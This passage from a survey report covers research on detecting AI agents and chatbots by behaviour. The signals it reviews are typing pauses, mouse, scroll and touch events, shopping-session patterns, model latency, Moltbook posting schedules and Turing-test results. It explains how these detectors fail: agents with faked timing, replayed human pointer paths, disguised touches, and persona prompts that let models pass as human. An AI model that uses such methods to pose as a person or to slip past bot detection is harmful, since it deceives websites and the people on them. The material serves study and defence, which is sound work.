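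Condrey measures this by giving each word or other unit of text a complexity score, such as how surprising it is after the words before it. He then calculates the rank correlation between these scores and the pauses before the units. The correlation is 1 if the longest pauses always come before the most complex units, and about 0 if there is no relationship. He reports values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. Because the measure compares each writer with themselves, a slow typist isn't automatically suspicious.

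Those numbers are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because the composing values come from essays and academic writing, and the copying values come from other datasets, including the Aalto sentences. The difference could be partly due to who was typing, what they typed or how the software recorded it. A better test would have the same people compose and copy similar texts.

Condrey also trained a classifier on essays by 4,971 writers and tested it only on writers it had not seen, which avoids one of the problems with a random split. The classifier distinguished real composition from several kinds of fake, ranging from copy-and-paste to deliberately forged timing, with an AUC of 0.83. But the link between pauses and content was only one of its seven features, so it is unclear how much that link contributed. The two most important features were how much the intervals varied and how similar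 each was to the one before. Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company whose name suggests a commercial interest in the method, and acknowledges that the results may not apply to children, second-language writers or people with motor impairments.

*On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) is more pessimistic about detectors that use timing alone. It considers a student who retypes a chatbot's essay by hand, so the keystrokes are human and only the words come from the chatbot. The paper puts the gap between composing and copying at about 1.28 standard deviations and argues that this is too small to be useful. A rough calculation supports this. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector that wrongly rejects 1% of honest writers would catch only about 15% of copiers. Condrey reports a larger gap of 1.82 standard deviations for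 his content-based measure, but a detector using it would still catch only about 31% under the same assumptions.

A browsing agent is much like the student copying out a chatbot's essay, because the language model usually produces the whole text before the automation layer enters any of it. Even an agent with a human typing rhythm would type like someone copying, unless its developers also added pauses and revisions that suited the text. Condrey argues that this would be hard to fake, since the pauses have to fit the wording at several levels at once. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it on an agent built to fake them. The closest case is FP-Agent's forum task, in which the agents wrote their own replies but entered them so fast that speed alone was enough to identify them.

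The distinction would be of limited use to most websites anyway. Typing a name or an address involves no composing. Condrey estimates that his measure becomes reliable for documents of more than 1,500 words, far longer than most forum posts. People also draft replies elsewhere and copy them out, so a site that treated copying as proof of an agent would flag those people too.

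## Mouse movement, touch and scrolling

A person has to move the pointer to a button before clicking it, and the page can record the pointer's path. A program can put the pointer on the button in a single step. In the studies so far, this difference is one of the clearest signs of a browsing agent.

### How a person reaches for a button

When a person moves a mouse to a target, the hand speeds up quickly, reaches its top speed around the middle of the movement and slows down near the target. This first movement covers most of the distance but often ends a little short or to one side, so one or two small corrections follow. The path usually bends slightly because the hand swings around the wrist and elbow. It also differs each time, even when the same person clicks the same button repeatedly.

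All of this follows from how people control their muscles. Signals to the muscles vary randomly, and vary more when the movement is more forceful, so fast movements are less accurate. People also need at least a tenth of a second to see and respond to an error, which is too slow to steer the fast part of a short reach. The quickest way to hit a small target is therefore a fast, rough movement followed by slower corrections.

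In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts showed that the time a reach takes depends on the distance to the target relative to the target's size. A common modern form of Fitts's law is:

T = a + b × log₂(D/W + 1)

T is the average time to reach the target, D is the distance to it, W is its width, and a and b are constants for a given person and device. Suppose a is 100 milliseconds and b is 150. Reaching a button 100 pixels wide from 300 pixels away takes 100 + 150 × log₂(4) = 400 milliseconds. Reaching a checkbox 20 pixels wide from the same distance takes 100 + 150 × log₂(16) = 700 milliseconds. A program that jumps to its target takes no longer to reach the checkbox than the button. One that glides at a constant speed takes longer over a longer distance, but it doesn't slow down for a small target.

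The law describes averages, but people differ a lot in how they point. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (2022) surveys attempts to use these differences to recognize individual users. The variety makes bot detection harder, because a website has to accept people with steady hands, people with trembling hands and people using cheap trackpads.

### Agents jump to what they click

Browsers typically report the pointer's position about once per screen refresh, so moving the pointer for 400 milliseconds on an ordinary 60 Hz display produces about 24 movement events. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the page logged only one movement event for each agent's click, at the place of the click, followed immediately by the press and release of the button. None of the agents moved the pointer continuously between clicks.

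The students' pointers left continuous trails, so the researchers could calculate their direction and curvature. Variation in curvature was among the most useful features for telling people from agents.

Kang and colleagues report that the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents moved the mouse more than 150 pixels in a task with a text field, while Skyvern and AutoGen moved it much less. They explain the difference by how the agents work. The first three choose a position on a screenshot and click there, while Skyvern and AutoGen choose from a list of the page's elements, which the automation layer can often operate without moving the pointer far. Kang and colleagues measured only the total length of the path, so a single jump of 150 pixels counts the same as a smooth movement of the same length. Their result is therefore compatible with the jumps that Wang and colleagues saw.

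*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) uses published logs to compare people with agents on default settings as they filled in two web forms. People averaged 110 pointer movements on the simpler form and 175 on the other, while the agents averaged about 21 on both. People typically paused on the target for 58 milliseconds before pressing the mouse button, and the agents for about 3. The human figures come from only 11 sessions, completed by six of the researchers who produced the logs.

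A jump doesn't prove that the visitor is an agent. When someone taps a touchscreen, browsers usually send the page a mouse movement, a press and a release at the same point, so that sites designed for a mouse still work. Wang and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern in agents. A real tap also produces touch events, which the site can use to distinguish it from an agent's click. Someone who moves between buttons with the Tab key and presses Enter produces clicks with no pointer movement.

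### Scrolling in jumps and bursts

None of the seven agents scrolled smoothly either. Skyvern and Manus mostly jumped to a part of the page in one step that took 0 milliseconds. Their scroll distances repeated from run to run, presumably because the button they needed to click was always in the same place. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in a series of short bursts, and Browser Use did both.

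Wang and colleagues think the agents that jump are reading the page's code, while those that scroll in bursts are working from screenshots and have to look for the button.

This is plausible, but Skyvern is a partial exception. According to Kang and colleagues, it takes screenshots as well as extracting a list of elements, yet it scrolls in jumps. How an agent specifies its target may matter more than whether it sees the page. The automation layer can find a named element anywhere on the page, but an agent that gives a position on a screenshot can only click what is already visible.

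The amount of scrolling is weaker evidence than its smoothness. Wang and colleagues found that the students scrolled for longer than most agents. A random value from the students would be higher than one from the agents about 83% of the time (rank-biserial correlation r = 0.67, where r = 2p − 1 and p is this probability). For scrolling distance, the probability was about 70% (r = 0.39). ChatGPT Agent was an exception, scrolling further and for longer than the students.

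People sometimes scroll in jumps too, for example when they search for a word within a page or click a link to a later section. A single jump is therefore weak evidence of automation, though a long visit with only jumps would be suspicious.

Another drawback of using the repeated distances as evidence is that they depend on the layout of the page, so a classifier that learned them on one site would have to learn new ones on the next. This may be part of why Wang and colleagues' behavioral classifier did so much worse on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

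### Detecting agents by what is missing

Choudhary and colleagues argue that agents are easy to detect because the page never receives some of the events a physical mouse produces. Their 1,025 sessions with Claude covered ten tasks, such as following links on Wikipedia and dragging an object. Their human data came from more than 14,000 CAPTCHA recordings.

The researchers drew each measurement for the simulated bots from a normal distribution whose mean and spread they chose. Some of these bots had no mouse events, some moved the mouse crudely, and some were meant to resemble people.

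As described earlier, three of the four detectors trained on only people and bots missed about a third of the agents, while XGBoost caught them all. The simulated bots may be partly responsible:

| Average | People | Crude bots (simulated) | Human-like bots (simulated) | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of a click | 110 ms | 50 ms | 85 ms | under 2 ms |
| Movement events per second | 15 | 2 | 8 | close to 0 |
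| Clicks just after a pointer jump | 5% | 55% | 18% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the agents are further from people than the bots are, but in the last row they are closer. A detector that learned to treat jumps as a sign of a bot could rate an agent as more likely to be human because it doesn't make them.

The zero in that row is surprising, since Wang and colleagues saw agents jump before every click. It probably arose because Playwright often clicked without any movement event that the page could log. The paper is inconsistent about this, though, as an appendix defines the measure differently and describes jumping and then clicking as typical of automation. In either case, the pointer doesn't travel to the button as it would if a person moved it.

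The 1,025 sessions also contained none of the events that a mouse wheel produces when someone scrolls. To see which measurements mattered most, Choudhary and colleagues removed them one at a time from a classifier trained on people, bots and agents. The classifier still identified every agent using only the rate of movement events and the spread of click durations. With the rate alone, it identified 70% of them.

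The classifier didn't need the measurements meant to capture pauses while the language model was processing, so it was recognizing the automation layer. A scripted bot that clicked through Playwright would presumably leave the same gaps. The classifier probably couldn't distinguish such a bot from an agent, but tests with simulated bots can't settle the question.

Missing events also explain why a more human path didn't help the agents. In another 1,274 sessions, the pointer followed either artificial paths or, in 524 cases, recordings of real people's movements. The classifiers with an "agent" category identified the agent in every session. According to Choudhary and colleagues, a program still produced the click at the end, with no movement leading into it. The test therefore used an incomplete imitation of human pointing. The researchers expect that agents whose input doesn't pass through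 this kind of automation would probably escape their detector.

They also call XGBoost's success in the two-category test "coincidental" because it relied on missing scroll events and missing movement before clicks. Yet they describe much the same clues as robust when their own three-category detector uses them. Adding a third category doesn't obviously make the clues more reliable.

### How far the missing-event result carries

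The human and agent data differ in how they were recorded, as well as in the tasks. The CAPTCHA recordings store the pointer's position at fixed intervals, by default 240 times a second, and the researchers reconstructed movements and clicks from these positions. The agent sessions are logs of events that the browser sent. This difference could affect both of the measurements that were enough to catch every agent. Choudhary and colleagues checked for task effects by leaving out typing and scrolling, but that doesn't remove the difference in recording. The missing wheel events are also weak evidence here, since people solving a CAPTCHA had nothing to scroll.

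The perfect score is also less precise than it looks. Each test run had about 154 agent sessions, so a run without errors is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.4%. The paper gives a much narrower range by pooling 22,990 predictions, but these cover only 2,299 sessions, each counted ten times. Most of the sessions with undisguised agents were also in the training data.

Every agent session used the same language model and automation layer. Choudhary and colleagues expect other tools that control Chrome through its DevTools Protocol to show the same gaps, but they say this is untested.

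Wang and colleagues' study supports the broader claim better. Its seven agents did the same tasks as the students, the same script logged them all, and the agents didn't all use the same automation layer. None of the agents produced the continuous movement of a physical mouse. So it seems fairly safe to say that the ordinary agents of 2026 don't move the mouse like people, though a detector's error rate on a real website is still unknown.

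### Artificial and replayed mouse movement

Researchers were generating artificial mouse movement before browsing agents were common. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien et al., 2022) used it to give detectors realistic fakes to train on, much like the keystroke generators described earlier. At the time, the only question was whether a visitor was a person or a scripted bot.

*How Effective Is Mouse Dynamics Against Web Bots?* (2026) uses data from two websites built for the study to compare bots of different sophistication. A random forest trained on labeled examples caught every bot that used artificial movement. Replays of recorded human movement were harder to catch, and the best defense depended on where the recording came from.

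The random forest still caught most cases in which the bot replayed movement from a different site, because users had to do different things on the two sites. A simple rule about the pattern of clicks also worked, but models trained without labeled examples struggled. When the recording came from the same site, the movement suited the page, so the effective defense was to compare the visit with earlier ones.

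The study did this with dynamic time warping, a method for comparing two recordings that may run at different speeds. It finds the cheapest way to match their points in order:

C(i, j) = d(i, j) + min[C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)]

Here d(i, j) is the distance between point i of one path and point j of the other, and C(i, j) is the smallest total distance when matching the paths up to those points. Two real reaches rarely match closely, so a very low total suggests a copy. The website can only make this comparison if it has the original recording.

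No detector could catch a perfect replay from the shape of a single path, because a person made that path. It would have to use other evidence, such as the layout of the page, an earlier visit or, in Choudhary and colleagues' case, the click. The bots that produced these replays followed a recording, but an agent that chooses where to click would need a path that fits each new target.

Whether classifiers detected agents with artificial movement again depended on what the classifiers were trained on. Nilforushan and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' published classifier classified such agents as human. Classifiers trained on the artificial movement could still partly distinguish it from people's, with an AUC of 0.72 for single movements and 0.78 for whole visits. A longer visit might make an agent easier to detect, since small differences can add up, but the whole-visit figure comes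 from only 21 visits, too few to show how much easier.

### Taps and swipes on a phone

A phone usually has no pointer, and an app can't detect where the finger is between touches, so it is normal for touches to jump from one button to another. The evidence for telling a person from an agent is in how long each touch lasts and what path a swipe takes.

Zhu and colleagues recorded people and agents using about 20 Chinese apps, including Weibo and Taobao. The agents were UI-TARS, AgentCPM, AutoGLM and two versions of Mobile-Agent-E, which all operate a phone through its screen. The people made 8,182 taps and 3,341 swipes, and the unmodified agents made 6,450 taps and 1,174 swipes.

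Most human taps lasted between 50 and 100 milliseconds, because a fingertip takes time to press down and lift off. The agents' taps lasted almost no time, because the software reported the touch and the release almost together. A rule that used only tap duration told agents from people with at least 98% accuracy in each of the five app categories.

The agents' swipes were straight lines, while people's curved and wobbled. For the social media apps, Zhu and colleagues report how well single measurements separated the two kinds of swipe:

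| Measurement | Accuracy (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|
| Greatest distance from a straight line | 99.7% |
| Duration | 85.8% |
| Average speed | 65.3% |
| Length of the path | 56.2% |

An agent's swipe was about as long as a person's and not very different in average speed, so these two measurements alone would be little help in telling them apart. With 24 measurements per swipe, a support vector machine was 98% to 99% accurate across the five categories, and XGBoost was between 99.5% and 100% accurate. Recognizing a phone's owner from one swipe is much harder, as Georgiev and colleagues' error rates showed.

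XGBoost stayed at least 94% accurate even when Zhu and colleagues disguised the agents' touches.

All the data came from one model of phone, the Xiaomi Mi Max 2, and about two-thirds of the human swipes came from the group labeled "young man". A wider mix of people and phones would probably produce a wider range of durations and speeds. The narrow sample matters less for straightness, since few people could swipe in a perfectly straight line even if they tried. The researchers also logged the phone's motion sensors, which they think would be hard for an agent to imitate, but their detectors used only the touch data.

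Some apps already react to agents on phones. In late 2025, the Nubia M153 came with ByteDance's Doubao assistant built in, which could operate other apps by simulating touches. Zhu and colleagues write that WeChat logged some of the phone's users out and that banking apps, including the Agricultural Bank of China's, showed security warnings. Reports suggested that WeChat's existing fraud controls caused the logouts and that the company hadn't targeted Doubao. It isn't clear whether these controls responded to the simulated touches or to something else, such as the special permission that lets the assistant create them.

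## Browsing choices, pauses and posting schedules

An agent that moved the mouse exactly like a person would still have to decide which page to open next and how long to stay there. Most evidence on these choices comes from online shopping, where companies have long recorded what people do.

### Shopping with and without a goal

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 31,865 shopping sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers, who left without buying in 86% of them. The customers searched 2.8 times per session on average, more than seven times as often as they used a filter. Many searches after the first reworded an earlier one or fixed a typo.

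*OPERA* (Wang, Lu et al., 2025) recorded 51 Amazon shoppers in more detail, using a browser extension that logged what they did over four weeks. Two-thirds of the recorded events were scrolls. In the cleaned data, 21% of clicks were on reviews, 6% on purchase buttons and 2% on filters. About 60% of sessions ended in a purchase, far more than in the first dataset, probably because the researchers recruited people who planned to buy something.

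An agent told to buy a keyboard has little reason to read reviews of one it has already rejected, or to leave and think about the purchase overnight. *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior* (Tang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents goal-oriented. Developers of these agents treat repeated comparison as a failure, but a simulation of human shoppers has to reproduce it.

Lu and colleagues found this bias in language models they asked to act as shoppers. Models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 stuck with their first search, used filters too often and bought too much. After searching for "disney gift", a person searched again for "disney gift card", while Claude clicked on a product. The researchers suspect that the models buy too much because common tests of web agents reward completed purchases. That seems plausible, but on a real website the operator's instructions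 would matter too, since people mostly send an agent to a shop to buy something.

Agents do take detours, but often because they are repeating failed actions. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on desktop computer tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview needed 56 steps per task on its lowest reasoning setting and 32.5 on the medium one. Many of the extra steps repeated something that had just failed, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. An agent's session can therefore be as long and indirect as a person's, with little comparison of options.

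A direct route to the checkout is weak evidence of an agent, because someone reordering printer ink takes one too.

### Predicting a shopper's next action

Both Amazon studies tested how well language models predict what a particular shopper does next. The model receives the current page and everything the shopper has done so far in the session. It must name the next action exactly, including the wording of a search or the product clicked. Neither test counts scrolling as an action.

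| Exact matches | Lu and colleagues' sessions | OPeRA |
|---|---|---|
| Best model without extra training | 11.9% (DeepSeek-R1) | 22.1% (GPT-4.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B without extra training | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on shopping sessions | 17.3% | 35.1% |

The trained versions also learned from another language model's made-up explanations of each action. Most of the improvement came from the shopping data, since Qwen2.5-7B still reached 16.7% and 32.0% without the explanations.

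These scores are weak evidence of whether an agent could pass as a shopper. Suppose ten products on a page are equally popular. A simulator that chose among them exactly as people do would match a given person's click only 10% of the time, and so would a second shopper, yet the simulator's clicks would be indistinguishable from people's. Neither study compares the models with a person attempting the same task, so it is hard to know how far 35% is from the best possible score. The models also worked from a simplified version of the page's code, while the shoppers could see the pictures.

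These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may well predict better, but that would not guarantee a realistic session.

### Why accurate steps can make an odd session

In the OPeRA test, the shopper left the site in 40 of 902 actions. A model that never predicts leaving is right about whether the shopper leaves 96% of the time, but it would never leave the site if it were browsing by itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 never predicted leaving. GPT-4.1 predicted it 29 times, fairly close to the actual 40, but only 5 of those predictions came at the right moment. GPT-4.1 might therefore pass a detector that counts how often visitors leave, but fail one that checks what they were doing just before.

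Small errors also add up over a session. Suppose people have a 10% chance of leaving after each action, and a simulator has a 5% chance. People's sessions would then average 10 actions and the simulator's 20. Prediction tests miss this because they give the model the real shopper's history at every step. A simulator browsing by itself has to build on its own earlier choices, including the odd ones.

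### RecVerse and training on whole sessions

Tang and colleagues built a simulator called RecVerse to deal with this problem. It uses a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, and works from screenshots of a shopping app's home feed. The data come from 5,274 real sessions by 5,222 users, averaging 13 steps per session. The researchers reconstructed the pages around each session, so the simulator can try an action the real user didn't take and show what would have followed.

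A purchase may depend on something the shopper saw many pages earlier. But giving the model more past screenshots improved accuracy only up to a point, then lowered it slightly. RecVerse therefore has three kinds of memory. Working memory holds the last few pages, with the model's reasoning and actions. Episodic memory is a written list of notable events in the session, and preference memory summarizes what the shopper seems to want, such as a cheap red dress. The model decides when to update the last two, and training shapes both those decisions and its clicks.

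RecVerse first learns to imitate logged actions. It then generates complete sessions, and one part of its reward compares the number of actions of each type with the real user's:

R = −Σ |simulator's count − person's count| / (person's count + 0.1)

The sum covers actions on items, such as clicking, adding to the cart and buying, but not scrolling or going back. For example, suppose the person clicks 4 items and adds 1 to the cart, while the simulator clicks 10 and adds none. If everything else matches:

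R = −(6/4.1 + 1/1.1) ≈ −(1.46 + 0.91) ≈ −2.37

A perfect match would score 0. The 0.1 prevents division by zero, but it also makes the penalties very uneven. The penalty is 0.91 if the person buys one item and the simulator buys none, but 1/0.1 = 10 if the person buys nothing and the simulator buys one item. If the person bought either one item or none, a simulator maximizing only this part of the reward should buy one only when it assigns at least a 92% probability to the person having done so.

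Another part of the reward depends on how similar the simulator's chosen products are to the person's, with purchases counting for more than clicks. Clicking on sneakers when the person clicked on sandals earns two-thirds of the full score, because both belong to "clothing" and "shoes" but differ at the third level of the shop's categories.

The table compares RecVerse with two earlier simulators, STA and RecAgent. STA also uses screenshots, but it was trained with a reward for each separate step. RecAgent is a prompted language model that was not trained on shopping sessions.

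| | Real users | RecVerse | STA | RecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per session | 13.5 | 16.3 | 17.3 | 7.4 |
| Clicks per item shown | 9.1% | 7.8% | 8.8% | 18.1% |
| Detail views per click | 29.6% | 32.9% | 15.0% | 80.1% |
| Cart additions per click | 15.9% | 20.0% | 15.6% | 80.1% |
| Purchases per click | 13.5% | 4.9% | 4.6% | 64.3% |

RecVerse is far more realistic than RecAgent, but its advantage over STA is less clear. STA came closer to real users on clicks and cart additions, while RecVerse came closer on session length and detail views. Both bought only about a third as often as people. The uneven penalty may have reduced RecVerse's purchases, but it can't be the main cause, because the version trained only by imitation bought almost as rarely (5.5%). A version built on a model twice as large came much closer to people on purchases, but it looked at product details less often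 than they did.

RecVerse picked at least one product that the real user had also picked in 10.5% of sessions, compared with 5.9% for STA. Human judges compared real sessions with simulated ones and chose the more realistic of each pair. They picked the real session 98% of the time against STA and 74% of the time against RecVerse. Guessing would give 50%. Spotting a simulated session is harder for a website, because it doesn't have a real session to compare with each suspicious one.

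Even a simulator that matched every number in the table could be easy to detect. The numbers are averages, so a simulator could match the first row by making every session 13 or 14 steps long, although real sessions vary in length. The reward also doesn't depend on the order of actions or the pauses between them. *ShopMind* (2026), a more recent simulator, is scored partly on how often one type of action follows another, which would reveal some unrealistic sequences. Tang and colleagues designed RecVerse to test recommendation systems and didn't try it against a bot detector.

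### Pauses while the model works

A browsing agent can't act until its model responds. Some agents call the model several times per action, for example to plan the step, find the right button and check the result.

In the phone study by Zhu and colleagues, the gaps between actions were mostly 5 to 10 seconds for UI-TARS and 50 to 80 seconds for Mobile-Agent-E. People's gaps were most often close to zero, with a long tail of longer pauses. Zhu and colleagues consider the agents' delays sufficient for reliable detection, but in their results for social media apps, a rule based only on these gaps was 88% accurate, well below the rule based on tap duration. A gap of 5 to 10 seconds isn't unusual in itself, since people also stop for several seconds to read, but a gap of a minute before every tap would be unusual.

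Some newer agents have narrowed the difference. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) puts a typical reasoning step for a browsing agent at 5 to 15 seconds. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 8 to 9 seconds per step on both reasoning settings. Other models were much faster overall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished a whole task in about 90 seconds on its low setting, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 268 seconds on medium and 492 on low.

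The shortest delays come from small models. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) measured a median of 1.5 seconds between the actions of an agent using GPT-5.4-mini, though this agent was debugging code and had no web pages to load. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026) sped up small web agents by adding components that choose an action directly instead of having the model write it out. This cut the model's time per step to 0.24 to 0.36 seconds, down from 0.37 to 0.41. These times exclude loading the page and carrying out the action, and at this speed the model is no longer the main reason for a pause.

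The rest of the software can also cause delays. Aggarwal and colleagues report that it typically takes 2 to 3 seconds to carry out an action and return a new screenshot. They built a version that took at most 28 milliseconds, but it could make agents slower. For example, GPT-6 Astra once received a screenshot taken before a "Save As" window had appeared, and 5.8 seconds later it asked for another.

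A delay can affect where an agent clicks as well as when. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026), an agent had to click on a moving balloon. It chose the right spot in its screenshot, but the balloon moved before the click arrived, and the click missed by 84 pixels. When the software updated the position just before clicking, success rose from 0% to 100%, even though the agent was no faster. On an ordinary website, repeated clicks where a button used to be might suggest an agent, although people also misclick when a page shifts as it loads.

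By redesigning the software surrounding a fairly large model, Chen and Wang also cut the median delay by 85.5% compared with an existing agent that used the same kind of model. With an 8-second deadline, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%.

Making an agent faster wouldn't by itself make its pauses look human. People tend to stay longer on a page with more to read, while an agent's delay depends heavily on how much text its model writes. A detector could check whether a visitor pauses longer on longer pages, and this might still work once agents are faster. The studies of agent speed don't test this method because they have no recordings of people on the same pages.

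### Posting times on Moltbook

Forum users can see when others post, so posting times are one of the few behavioral signatures they can check themselves. Several studies in 2026 examined posting times on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. People set up these agents and can tell them what to post, so the usual question is whether an agent posted by itself or because a person had just prompted it.

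Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software with a "heartbeat" that wakes an agent at regular intervals. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reasoned that an agent left to itself should post regularly, while a person prompting it would make the timing irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours give a value of about 0.1. Intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 4 and 11.7 hours have the same mean but give about 1.2.

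Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were in between. Six Moltbook topics drew wide attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and none started with a clearly autonomous account.

An irregular schedule is weak evidence that a person influenced an agent's posts. *Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that a very regular schedule can show that an account is automated, but lists several reasons an agent might depart from its schedule without a person prompting it. Another user may mention the agent, the site may limit its requests, its owner's laptop may shut down, or the agent may wake up and decide not to post.

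Skipped posts and outages can change how Li's method classifies an agent. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and independently posts with probability p each time. The coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is then √(1 − p). If it stays silent on more than a quarter of its wake-ups, the value is above 0.5, and the method no longer classifies it as autonomous. A single outage can have an even larger effect. An agent with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a value of about 1.4, so the method would classify it as human-influenced.

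The 44-hour gap corresponds to roughly how long Moltbook was offline after a security breach, and Li uses the shutdown as the main test of the method. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to autonomous agents resuming before people did. The figures cover different periods and could both be right, but the explanations contradict each other. Operators also had to arrange for every agent to log in again after the restart. Li acknowledges not knowing the true status of any account.

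Automated posting can be very irregular. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of a 40-day study. For 99 of them, the coefficient of variation was above 0.7. One had posted or commented 58,995 times, with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. These accounts acted in rapid bursts with long breaks between them. They are an extreme group, and the measure included comments, which Li left out, so the two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the results show that irregular timing doesn't prove a person wrote the posts.

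Operators also choose different schedules. Li describes a heartbeat of four hours or more, while Zerhoudi and colleagues and *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) give OpenClaw's default as 30 minutes. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports waking its agents every 20 minutes and sometimes restarting them by hand after technical problems. A detector that looked for one interval would miss many agents.

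Activity around the clock is another possible clue that an account is automated, since people have to sleep, but a nightly break doesn't show that an account belongs to a person. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the 20 most active agents it examined were all more active at some hours than others, and several posted mostly within a window of two to six hours. One was almost equally active at every hour, and its variation was detectable only with a statistical test on its many posts.

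These studies can't measure how often a forum would mistake a person for an agent, because Moltbook has no openly human accounts for comparison. On ordinary forums, some people and companies schedule their posts, so even an account that posts at perfectly regular times may publish text that a person wrote.

A single post usually reveals even less. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that an operator can tell an agent what to write and when, so the post may look just like one the agent wrote unprompted. The exception is a reply that comes too quickly for an operator to have written instructions for it. On Moltbook, half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds of the post, and a tenth within 6 seconds. On an ordinary forum, a detailed reply to a long post after 6 seconds would be good evidence of automation, whatever the account's usual schedule.

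## Conversational style

Forum users can check when an account posts, but they mostly judge it by its words. Suppose someone asks on a neighborhood forum whether the number 14 bus is running during a strike. One reply reads "14s running but like once an hour". Another reads "Route 14 is operating on a reduced schedule, with departures approximately every 60 minutes. Safe travels!" The second reply uses longer words, has no mistakes, and is more cheerful than the question called for. Many readers would suspect that a language model wrote it, though a bus company employee might write the same thing.

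In a live chat, the delay before each reply is also evidence, since few people can type three careful sentences in two seconds. If an account mentions a husband in one thread and living alone since college in another, a language model may have invented both details. But few readers check old posts, and people lie about themselves too. A classifier can use all of this evidence, along with measurements no reader would make, such as the average word length in 500 posts.

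### Jones and Bergen's Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a person in conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a test close to his design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which the journal PNAS published in 2026. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to choose which was the person. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts, reports 284 participants, with eight rounds each. Some were undergraduates at UC San Diego, and the others came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

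GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B played both with and without a persona prompt, which told the model to adopt a particular human character and style of writing. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports how often interrogators picked each system as the person:

| System | With persona prompt | Without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | – | 23% |
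| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

Interrogators mistook ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the person in almost a quarter of its rounds, so a pass rate well above zero is weak evidence of a good imitation.

A perfect imitation would score 50%, because the interrogator would have nothing to go on. LLaMa's 56% is statistically compatible with that, but GPT-4.5's 73% isn't. The interrogators noticed a real difference between GPT-4.5 and people but took it as a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human. If the two conversations are independent, the limit on the AUC given earlier also applies to choices between one person and one agent, so the 73% implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least about 0.27.

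The persona prompt roughly doubled how often GPT-4.5 was judged human. Bergen says the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that they may not be able to work out on their own how to seem human. An agent whose operator never asked it to pass as a person would therefore probably do much worse than 73%.

According to *Inverse Turing Bench*, Jones and Bergen found that people's accuracy had no consistent link to their age, self-reported knowledge of language models or how often they used chatbots. The undergraduates did slightly better than the Prolific group, possibly because they could ask about the campus they shared with the human witness.

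### Other lengths and other judges

Some tests give the judge only one partner, so there is no real person to compare with. In *Human or Not?* (2023), an online game with over 1.5 million players, people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was a person. *Who are you?* (2026) puts the figure for bots at 60%. If we treat these as a false positive rate of 27% and a recall of 60%, TV was at least 0.33, even in two-minute chats.

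*Who are you?* also describes an earlier two-party test by Jones and Bergen, in which judges took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a person in 49.7% of games. The target in a two-party test is the rate for real people, whom the judges called human in 66% of games, so GPT-4 fell short.

Evidence on longer conversations is mixed. UC San Diego says that models passed as human in both five-minute and 15-minute conversations, but doesn't give separate rates. In another team's three-party test of GPT-4 Turbo, which had no time limit, all but one participant identified the model. That model was older and the set-up differed in other ways, so the extra time may not explain the result.

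A larger study by a team from Harvard, MIT, Nanyang Technological University and other institutions, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, suggests that judges are better at telling people from machines when they ask their own questions. Antipov (2026) describes its 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*. People who read finished conversations recognized 66% of human replies and 47% of machine replies, an average of 56.5%. When judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo themselves through a mobile app, they made no mistakes in ten conversations. They asked about family, feelings and personal experience, and the model sometimes refused to answer. Typing speed and message length gave further clues.

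Ten conversations is a very small sample, and the refusals were a weakness of that model. In a follow-up with 28 people and 188 tests, the researchers used Llama 3 70B Instruct without its safety restrictions, and the judges were no longer always right. Questioning helps most when the model has a habit that the right question can reveal.

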